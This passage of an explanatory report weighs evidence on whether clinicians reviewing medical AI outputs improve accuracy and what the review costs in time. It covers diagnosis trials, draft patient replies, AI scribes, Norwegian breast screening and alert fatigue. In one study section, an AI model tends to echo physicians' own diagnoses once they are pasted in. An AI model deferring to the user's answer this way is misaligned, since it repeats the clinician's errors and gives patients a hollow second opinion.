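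Whether a clinician improves on the AI alone depends on how much harm the errors they catch would have done, compared with the harm from the errors they add. Even very harmful AI errors do not justify review if the clinician misses them.

### The argument that review will make care worse

In a *JAMA* essay published in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that as AI improves, keeping doctors in the loop to correct it will probably harm patients. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they say large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, already surpass physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, adding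 the human makes the result worse than AI alone. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

Two of the four stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Prasad, a physician who writes about medical evidence, replied to critics of these interests that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. If he is right, that is a reason to check the evidence in those essays too.

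Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Emanuel says that doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors," and that the better the AI is, the more likely a given correction is to be a mistake. The arithmetic supports this if doctors' habits stay the same as the AI improves. A doctor who caught 40% of this AI's errors would have to spoil fewer than one in 2,500 of its correct outputs to improve on the AI alone.

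But doctors' habits may change. A doctor who approves every output leaves the AI's error rate unchanged, so the review wastes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. The essay's conclusion therefore holds only if doctors keep overruling an AI that is nearly always right. Suppose that, as an AI improves to a 1% error rate, its reviewers come to catch only 20% of its errors. If they still wrongly override 1% of correct outputs, review raises the error rate to about 1.8%. If that share has also fallen to 0.1%, review lowers the error rate to about 0.9%.

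Emanuel and his co-authors expect overruling to persist because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when told it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The dermatologists fit this pattern, since they took correct advice in only a tenth of the cases where they had been wrong. But the physicians who believed an AI's meaningless labels over their own patients' recoveries trusted the machine too much. Doctors evidently err in both directions, so a hospital cannot know which way its own doctors lean without testing them.

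The essay's other reason is deskilling, in which clinicians who rely on AI become worse at working without it. Researchers have already seen this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If deskilling spreads, reviewers will catch fewer errors, and the break-even point will rise.

### The reviews of past experiments

The main support for the claim that humans worsen the results of a better AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments from many fields. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different kinds of score could be combined. On average, humans working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and worse when it was the AI. They still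 beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that they did so in 85% of studies.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and only about 20 were in medicine. According to epocrates, the *JAMA* essay dismisses a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is inconsistent, because the same standard would exclude most of the evidence that hybrids do worse.

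Newer evidence restores some support for the argument. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They again fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations, so the shortfall is not limited to older software.

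It is still a weak guide to any particular clinic. The papers cover many occupations, and "performance" includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher also makes the team look somewhat worse than it is, because the higher score in a small experiment is often partly luck.

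In the new analysis, combinations of humans and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this, but it is a reason to doubt that results for one way of combining a doctor with an AI apply to every other.

A review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues, shared with a health information forum in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. But Medical Economics reports that clinicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

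### Comparisons on written cases

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial that did most to start this debate. Researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians had a language model, and half had only conventional resources such as reference works. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%.

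The physicians in this study could ask a chatbot whatever they liked, but nobody showed them a finished AI answer to approve or change. The researchers suggested that many did not know how to use the chatbot well, so some may never have obtained the AI's best answer. The result therefore doesn't show that doctors wrongly override good AI answers when they review them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and gave them a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. It then compared its analysis with the physician's, listing where they agreed and disagreed and criticising both. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Physicians who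 saw it first scored 85% on average. The other group averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%.

Most of the gap between the AI and the doctors using it disappeared with a better design. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the AI-alone figure comes from 30 responses to six cases, which is too few to show that the doctors matched the AI. There was also no sign that they improved on it.

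The AI's advice also did some harm. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In those 12, physicians moved from a better answer of their own to a worse one, so the cases are not wrongful overrides. One physician corrected the AI for describing a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, which starts at 100.4°F, and the AI accepted the correction.

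Everett and colleagues unexpectedly found that when physicians went first and pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, the AI tended to echo them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats the doctor's mistakes is of little use as a second opinion. A hospital that wants its doctors to judge first should have the AI produce its own answer before it receives theirs.

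Treatment decisions show a similar pattern to diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared new results with those of an earlier study of five written cases about managing patients. Physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 34%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. A newer model, o1-preview, scored 89% alone, which shows how fast the AI improved. Nobody tested physicians with o1-preview, so we don't know how a physician's review would have changed its answers.

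| Study | Cases | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, 50 physicians | 6 written cases, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians | Same 6 cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Earlier GPT-4 study in Brodeur and colleagues | 5 written cases, management | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

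The scores come from different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. In every row, the clinician with AI did better than the clinician alone but no better than the AI alone.

In some other studies, however, physicians did improve on the AI alone. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarises a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Lam and colleagues, in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, raters compared explanations of end-of-life care in simulated intensive care cases and preferred drafts that a physician had revised to those by the AI alone or a physician alone. The revised drafts' margin over physicians working alone was much larger for empathy than for medical validity, and none of the healthcare professionals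 who gave ratings was a board-certified intensive care specialist. Still, the task is much like editing a reply to a patient, and the result is a reason not to extend findings about diagnosis to every kind of output.

Many of the other studies in the *JAMA* essay tested doctors and AI separately. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who worked on a subset. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such results are evidence that the AI's error rate is lower than a doctor's, but they don't measure the catch rate or the wrongful override rate, and the effect of review depends on both.

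### Comparisons on real patients

Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Someone has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down correctly. A commenter on Prasad's post argued that this could explain why physicians added nothing to the AI in the 2024 trial, since the facts they were given had no errors to correct. In a clinic, the reviewer may be the only person who notices that the record is wrong.

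Brodeur and colleagues ran a test closer to clinical practice, using the written records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They gave each record, as it stood at three points in the patient's care, to OpenAI's o1 model and to two experienced physicians. Two other physicians then scored the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
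|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages show how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The AI's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, it led the better physician by two patients out of 76. o1 dates from late 2024, so current models would probably do better.

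The patients were real, but the physicians in the comparison could not see or question them, and the study had no group in which a physician reviewed the AI's answer. The AI outperformed the physicians, but this does not imply that such a review would have done harm. At triage, the AI was wrong about a third of the patients. A reviewer who corrected 40% of those errors would have improved on the AI alone as long as she changed fewer than about 20% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers do not think their results show that AI is ready to practise alone. Brodeur pointed out in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose a patient to harm.

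Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely more on Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real patient visits, which they discuss in a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). An AI questioned each patient through an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's.

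This is the best evidence for their position because it compares an AI's advice with the decisions of physicians who could consult that advice, for patients whose information the AI had gathered. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists some limitations. The visits were virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. The AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and the experienced physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. Physicians who had access to a recommendation also may not have reviewed it. The result suggests that physicians may not improve on an AI that uses selective deferral, handling simple cases and passing on the ones it is unsure about. It does not show what would happen if the AI had to handle every case.

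Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it curated facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts that AI can yet get those facts from patients, and cites an Oxford study in which AI did substantially worse at diagnosis when laypeople prompted it than when it received written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. A participant who read that a patient had the worst headache of their life might type "bad headache," but the patient would not have. They point instead to AMIE, a Google system that expert physicians rated well above doctors at taking a history in 159 simulated consultations. Their criticism of the Oxford design is fair, but the patients in the AMIE study were actors. People with real symptoms may leave out something important because they don't know it matters, and neither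 study tested that.

In a 2023 randomised trial, which the *JAMA* essay also cites, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. The trial is encouraging evidence for AI in a narrow, repetitive task, but it also had no group in which a physician checked the AI's doses.

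### What counts as a better result

Critics of the essay also object to its measure of success. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care, in which improving a measurable step often failed to make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI advice improved clinicians' documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The trial shows that better scores for diagnosis and planning, which make up most of the essay's evidence, may not mean better health, though it tested AI as an aid to clinicians and so doesn't show that AI alone would fail. Ranji wants comparisons in real practice that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience.

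His standard applies equally to doctors who review AI. If researchers have not shown that AI alone improves patients' health, they have not shown that having doctors review every output does either. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* that rigorous evidence centred on patients remains scarce.

The physicians' associations say AI should support doctors' judgment. The American Medical Association calls it "augmented intelligence" for this reason, and the American College of Physicians says it should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions. John Whyte of the AMA also criticised the essay's evidence. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wired article, he said that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the essay's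 conclusions. Emanuel concedes the point about simulations. He told Southwick that few studies have taken place in real clinics, which he blamed on the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. Both sides therefore want more trials, though the AMA's position would keep a physician in charge whatever the results on accuracy.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman give a reason for that position that doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate. Rodman helped run both the emergency study and the trial with 70 physicians, and has done unrelated work for Google. In a commentary summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnosis, but write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine." They argue that choosing a treatment is different from diagnosis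 because it involves deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and someone has to answer for that decision.

If they are right, some overrides that look wrong are good decisions. A doctor who stops a frail patient's blood pressure drug because it makes her dizzy may lose a mark on a written case scored against the guideline, even though the patient is better off. Experiments that score treatment this way will overstate the harm doctors do when they overrule an AI. But a doctor can also pass off an ordinary mistake as a judgment about the patient. A hospital can tell the two apart by asking doctors to record why they overrode the AI and having someone else judge those reasons against what the patient wanted.

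Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome." Many current arrangements would fail this condition. A doctor who approves renewals in bulk for patients she will never meet does little reasoning about each decision and has little stake in the outcome. The argument supports keeping a doctor involved when a patient has a real choice between risks, but it gives much less support to having a doctor sign off a routine output with a single right answer.

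## Measuring the clinician time that review takes

A doctor who signs off on routine AI outputs may add little accuracy, but she still spends time on each one. The time depends on whether she accepts the output, corrects it, or rejects it and does the work herself.

### Working out the saving

Let T be the time a task takes without AI, r the time to read the AI's output, m the time to correct a usable output, and p the share of outputs that are usable. The clinician reads every output, corrects the usable ones and redoes the rest, so the average time per case is:

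r + pm + (1 − p)T

The time saved is T minus this, which simplifies to:

p(T − m) − r

Suppose a doctor takes 3 minutes to write a reply to a patient unaided, half a minute to read an AI draft, and 1 minute to edit a usable one. Editing a usable draft takes 2 minutes less than writing a reply, but the doctor spends half a minute reading every draft, so drafts save time only if more than 25% are usable. If 60% are usable, the average reply takes 2.3 minutes and the doctor saves 42 seconds. If only 20% are usable, she loses 6 seconds per message.

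The break-even point depends heavily on how carefully the clinician reads. If checking each draft against the medication list takes her a minute, half of the drafts must be usable for her to break even. If it takes two minutes, she saves no time even when every draft is usable. Skimming can therefore make the drafts look efficient, but it also lets errors reach patients.

Drafts for messages that need no answer add to review time. In the New York health system where 80% of messages got no response, the software produced five drafts for every reply sent. Reading all five would take a doctor 2.5 minutes, while a usable draft would save her at most 2 minutes.

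The formula compares reviewed AI with no AI at all. Someone deciding whether to drop the review needs to compare reviewed AI with an AI that sends its own replies, which would take none of the doctor's time. In that comparison, keeping her involved takes the whole 2.3 minutes. It helps to express this time per error corrected. If an AI is wrong in 10% of outputs and doctors catch 60% of its errors, half a minute's reading per output comes to about 8 minutes for each error corrected. If the AI is wrong in 1% and doctors catch 20%, they spend more than four hours reading for each error they correct. That may still be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous, but a hospital should know the figure before deciding whether to keep the review.

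### Replies to patients

In practice, usable drafts have saved far less than 2 minutes each. The best-designed study is an older one, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 52 physicians at UC San Diego Health to get AI drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who got none. Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by 21.8%, had no clear effect on writing time, and made replies 17.9% longer. Median reading time in the group that started first rose by only 5 seconds, from 26 to 31.

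Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, at a Dutch university hospital where 100 physicians sent 919 replies. The physicians saw the draft alongside the patient's message and chose to start from it or from a blank page.

| How the physician replied | Replies | Median reading time | Median writing time | Median total |
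|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft, kept less than 10% | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Physicians kept a fair amount of the draft in only a quarter of all replies. When they did, they wrote faster but read for longer, and the 4-second difference in total time could easily have been due to chance. The median total time was longest when they started from the draft and then discarded most of it.

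These physicians chose when to use a draft, so the three groups of messages may have differed in difficulty. The physicians who started from a blank page had also seen a draft, so the 157 seconds isn't a true unaided time. Part of any time saved went into longer replies, with a median of 54 words when physicians kept much of the draft and 34 when they started from a blank page. If patients benefit from the extra words, the time measurements don't capture that gain in quality.

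In the New York system, staff who were shown a draft started from it 19.4% of the time. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, these replies took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch. Saving 24 seconds on a fifth of the drafts works out to less than 5 seconds per draft shown. Spending six seconds looking at each unused draft would cancel that saving, and NYU Tandon reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often did offset it.

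The time saved also depends on who reviews the draft. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a pilot with 323 participants in 13 specialties, in which using a draft saved support staff 23 seconds per message but clinicians only 3. Support staff may have saved more time because they answer more of the routine questions. If so, a clinic would save more time by offering drafts for appointment queries than for questions like the one about ibuprofen.

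*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found that the live studies showed inconsistent time savings. The four live studies described here took place in 2023 and 2024, and current models probably write better drafts. Better drafts would be usable more often and need less editing. They wouldn't shorten the reading unless doctors read less carefully, so reading time limits how much time even a perfect drafting tool can save.

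Researchers have also tried to estimate editing work without timing clinicians. The Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with real replies in 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. This shows how much a draft differs from what a physician would send, but not how long the physician would need to review it. A doctor may need longer to check one doubtful dose than to rewrite a paragraph of pleasantries. The team has left measuring actual editing time to future work (Patient Care Online, 2026).

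### Visit notes

The evidence on AI scribes is better and more favourable. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of working. Over two months, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group. It fell by 1.7% with DAX, a difference that could be due to chance.

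UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. Physicians in the control group, who had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds of the improvement can be credited to Nabla. Without the control group, the benefit would have appeared almost twice as large.

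Many hospitals have only a before-and-after comparison. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the patient's record before they got AI summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. The UCLA physicians achieved the same 18-second reduction on their notes without AI.

The UCLA averages understate the time the scribe saved when physicians used it, because Nabla users turned it on in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole 23-second saving came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds per drafted note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* gives a similar estimate of 73 seconds saved per patient in emergency care, or about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift if a physician used the scribe for all 20 patients. Those emergency visits were not randomised, so physicians may have used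 the scribe for patients whose notes were easier to write.

In a second randomised trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe at staggered start dates. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that they spent 21 fewer minutes on notes and 30 fewer minutes working outside their normal hours. The after-hours figure depends partly on extreme values, which Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, attribute to converting the log data to a standard eight-hour day. When they removed the top 3% of values, the after-hours saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. A similar check barely changed the saving on notes, which was still about 20 minutes.

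The largest comparison followed more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes and 6,770 who did not, at five US institutions. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation (10%) and that their after-hours work didn't change significantly. Their total time in the record fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent a little of the saved time on other tasks in the record. The researchers scaled the 16- and 13-minute figures to eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*.

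Saving 16 minutes a day gives a clinician with five full clinic days 80 minutes a week, enough for several short appointments, but adopters saw only half an extra patient a week. Most of the time saved evidently wasn't used to see more patients. Perhaps it went into longer visits or an earlier finish. Those may be good uses of it, but a hospital that expects scribes to create appointments will be disappointed unless it also changes the schedule.

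Simulations show much larger savings in documentation time. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated consultation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a 69% reduction in documentation time. However, the consultations were not significantly shorter overall. *For the record* cites an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note in simulation, about as long as the UCLA physicians took to write a note before they had a scribe.

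*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing. The tools shortened documentation time on average, but results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that small studies with weaker effects may be missing from the literature. A saving of 10% to 15% is a safer planning assumption than the simulation figure, and a hospital should expect less if its doctors use the scribe for fewer than half of visits.

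### Minutes saved and effort reported

Clinicians often report that AI makes their work easier even when logs show that it saves little or no time. In the UCLA trial, physicians' ratings of their task load, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 40 points relative to the control group with DAX, which saved no measurable time, and by 32 points with Nabla, which did save time. In *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, the share of surveyed clinicians at Mass General Brigham who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% within six weeks of getting a scribe.

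Clinicians' estimates of the time AI saves them are also unreliable. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, users of generative AI estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of similar non-users.

The relief may still be real, because correcting a page of text can be less tiring than composing one, and a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-site study, thinks the minutes saved probably don't fully explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies found. But clinicians in these studies knew whether they had the tool, and those who volunteered to try it may have expected it to help.

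Review may also take less effort because clinicians have stopped checking carefully. A burnout survey can't distinguish a doctor who types less because of the tool from one who no longer looks for errors. A hospital that sees effort fall should also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Images and chatbot consultations

It is unclear whether radiologists read images faster or slower with the AI's marks on the screen. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, note that studies of three-dimensional mammography with AI have had varying results, and they do not assume any change in reading time in their own estimates. Either effect is plausible, because a mark can draw the eye to a lesion sooner, but the radiologist still has to search the rest of the image and examine and dismiss each false mark.

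Physicians can also review an AI's work after it has interviewed a patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, took each patient's history by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then drafted a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later read and edited both, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

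Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation time comes from an earlier study with a different group of physicians, and typed consultations may be slower than spoken ones. The 40% figure also excludes follow-up. Physicians declined to send the message in 6.7% of cases, and if each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

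The physicians judged that 40% of the note's sections needed edits that were likely to be clinically relevant. Independent evaluators found that the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13, although the physicians had spent more than half the time of a consultation on each case. The physicians' edits may have helped more in other parts of the note, since a common edit was to say when the patient needed more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the setup didn't match normal practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

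Reviewing the chatbot's cases took slightly longer than reviewing cases prepared by nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors, probably because its notes were wordier. Shortening the notes would be an easy way to reduce review time, provided they still included the facts a reviewer needs to spot a mistake.

### What Norway would gain

A large saving on one task may free little of a department's time. In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. Hovda and colleagues estimated how much time the country would save if AI replaced one of them.

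The programme screened 247,122 women in 2024. At one minute per reading, two readings per woman take 8,237 hours, or 6.5 person-years if a radiologist works seven hours a day, 180 days a year. Replacing one reader would halve this to 3.3 person-years. But the 16 breast centres have 70.7 radiologist positions between them, and those radiologists spend most of their time on other work, including patients with symptoms. The reduction is about 4.5% of their total time, or roughly a fifth of a radiologist position per centre.

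The one-minute figure is deliberately generous. The measured average was 41 seconds, which would bring the saving down to about 3%.

Extra recalls can easily cancel the time saved by removing one reading. When the programme calls a woman back for further tests, a radiologist spends about an hour on her assessment. Removing a reading saves a minute per woman screened, so one extra recall for every 60 women uses up the saving. That would raise the recall rate by 1.7 percentage points, from the current 3.2% to about 4.9%. The table applies the time estimates of Hovda and colleagues to several recall rates, assuming that the consensus meetings on suspicious images are unchanged.

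| Arrangement | Reading | Consensus meetings | Recall assessments | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, 3.2% recalled | 6.5 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| One radiologist and AI, 2.0% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| One radiologist and AI, 3.2% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| One radiologist and AI, 4.5% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 15.0 |
| One radiologist and AI, 5.5% recalled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 17.0 |

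At a recall rate of 5.5%, the radiologists would have more work than they did before using the AI. Hovda and colleagues don't expect a rise that large, since prospective studies have found no change in recall or a modest increase. More consensus meetings would have a smaller effect on workload. If the share of women whose images went to a meeting rose from 7.2% to 10%, the extra meetings would use up about 1.2 of the 3.3 person-years saved.

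The estimate uses approximate staffing figures that include some vacant positions, so reading may take up a somewhat larger share of the radiologists' actual time. A department that only read screening images would save close to half its time, but most Norwegian centres would save a few hours a week. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers.

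### Alert fatigue

Some AI tools add to clinicians' work by interrupting them. Clinicians who get too many warnings can develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss them without proper thought. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, writes that hospital staff can face dozens of alerts in a shift and must document a response to many of them, even trivial ones. Tools from different vendors can also produce overlapping or conflicting alerts in the same record system.

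Suppose a nurse gets 40 alerts in a shift and spends half a minute on each. That takes 20 minutes, more than the average clinician in the five-site study saved with a scribe. If one alert in ten is useful, she spends 5 minutes for each useful alert. The larger problem comes when she stops giving each alert half a minute, because she may then dismiss the four useful ones along with the other 36.

Better predictions don't solve the workload problem if the number of alerts keeps growing. Modi cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more frequent alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. A hospital that tests each new tool separately can miss this problem, because clinicians have to divide their limited attention among all the tools.

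Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians reject, but this number is hard to interpret on its own. An override rate of 90% could mean that nine alerts in ten were wrong and clinicians rejected them correctly, or that tired clinicians were rejecting nearly everything. A low rate may also mislead, because some clinicians will accept advice they doubt if rejecting it requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click. To tell whether clinicians are deciding well, the hospital has to have someone review a sample of both accepted and rejected alerts and judge which decisions were right.

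In the opinion piece *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should prepare routine, low-risk work in batches for clinicians to review, and that the software should deliberately slow clinicians down at high-risk steps. Batching should reduce interruptions, but a clinician with 50 similar items to approve may stop reading them.

### Costs that time logs miss

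Most of the figures above come from software that records when a user opens and closes a message, note or image. Researchers usually remove very long times, assuming the clinician had stopped to do something else. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages with reading times above 10 minutes or writing times above 6 minutes. Hovda and colleagues dropped readings longer than 10 minutes. These were only 0.6% of the total, but removing them lowered the average from 48 seconds to 41. Such exclusions are reasonable for estimating how long an uninterrupted task takes. But interruptions are part of the working day, and if a tool causes more of them, the exclusions will hide some of the time it adds.

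Logs can also fail to show whether a review took place. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* left out another 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. The researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians had accepted those notes as drafted, discarded them or edited them later in another system. An average editing time based on the remaining notes is therefore a poor guide to how long clinicians spend on a typical draft.

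Direct observation avoids some of these problems. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed 169 consultations, 78 with a scribe and 91 without. But observation is expensive, and this study included only nine clinicians, who knew they were being watched.

Disagreeing with an AI creates work that may not be recorded as time spent using the tool. Modi calls the effort of confirming or rejecting AI recommendations "verification work". When the software flags a patient as high risk, the doctor may have to look up the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record why she disagrees, even if she has just examined the patient and found nothing wrong. The endocrinologist does the same kind of work when he writes a justification for skipping a biopsy, and a time study that measures only how long he looks at the AI's output will not count that time.

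Training takes time too. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of instruction in AI. A clinician who saves 16 minutes a day would need 75 working days to recover that time. Most hospitals require much less training, but it still takes time. In the Dutch hospital, each physician had to complete an online course before using the drafts. Clinicians and technical experts had already refined the AI's instructions over several rounds, testing each version on at least 20 old messages per category. Six physicians had then tried the system for three months in a dummy environment.

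This work continues after the tool goes live. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can change a scribe without notice, so the version in week 15 may not behave like the one in week 2. Their health system checks usage and documentation data over rolling two-week periods and investigates any significant shift. Some savings also don't appear in physicians' logs. As UW Health expanded its AI scribe, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

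Hovda and colleagues warn that validation, pilot testing and quality checks need radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff, who are often already scarce. In Norway, the 3.3 person-years saved come to about 37 working days a year for each centre. If a radiologist at each centre spent that long checking the AI, the saving would be gone.

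## Allowing for a shortage of clinicians

Where clinicians are scarce, the time they spend checking AI makes other patients wait, and some places have no clinician to do the checking. Official counts show a large shortage, but their totals differ widely because they measure different things.

### How many clinicians are missing

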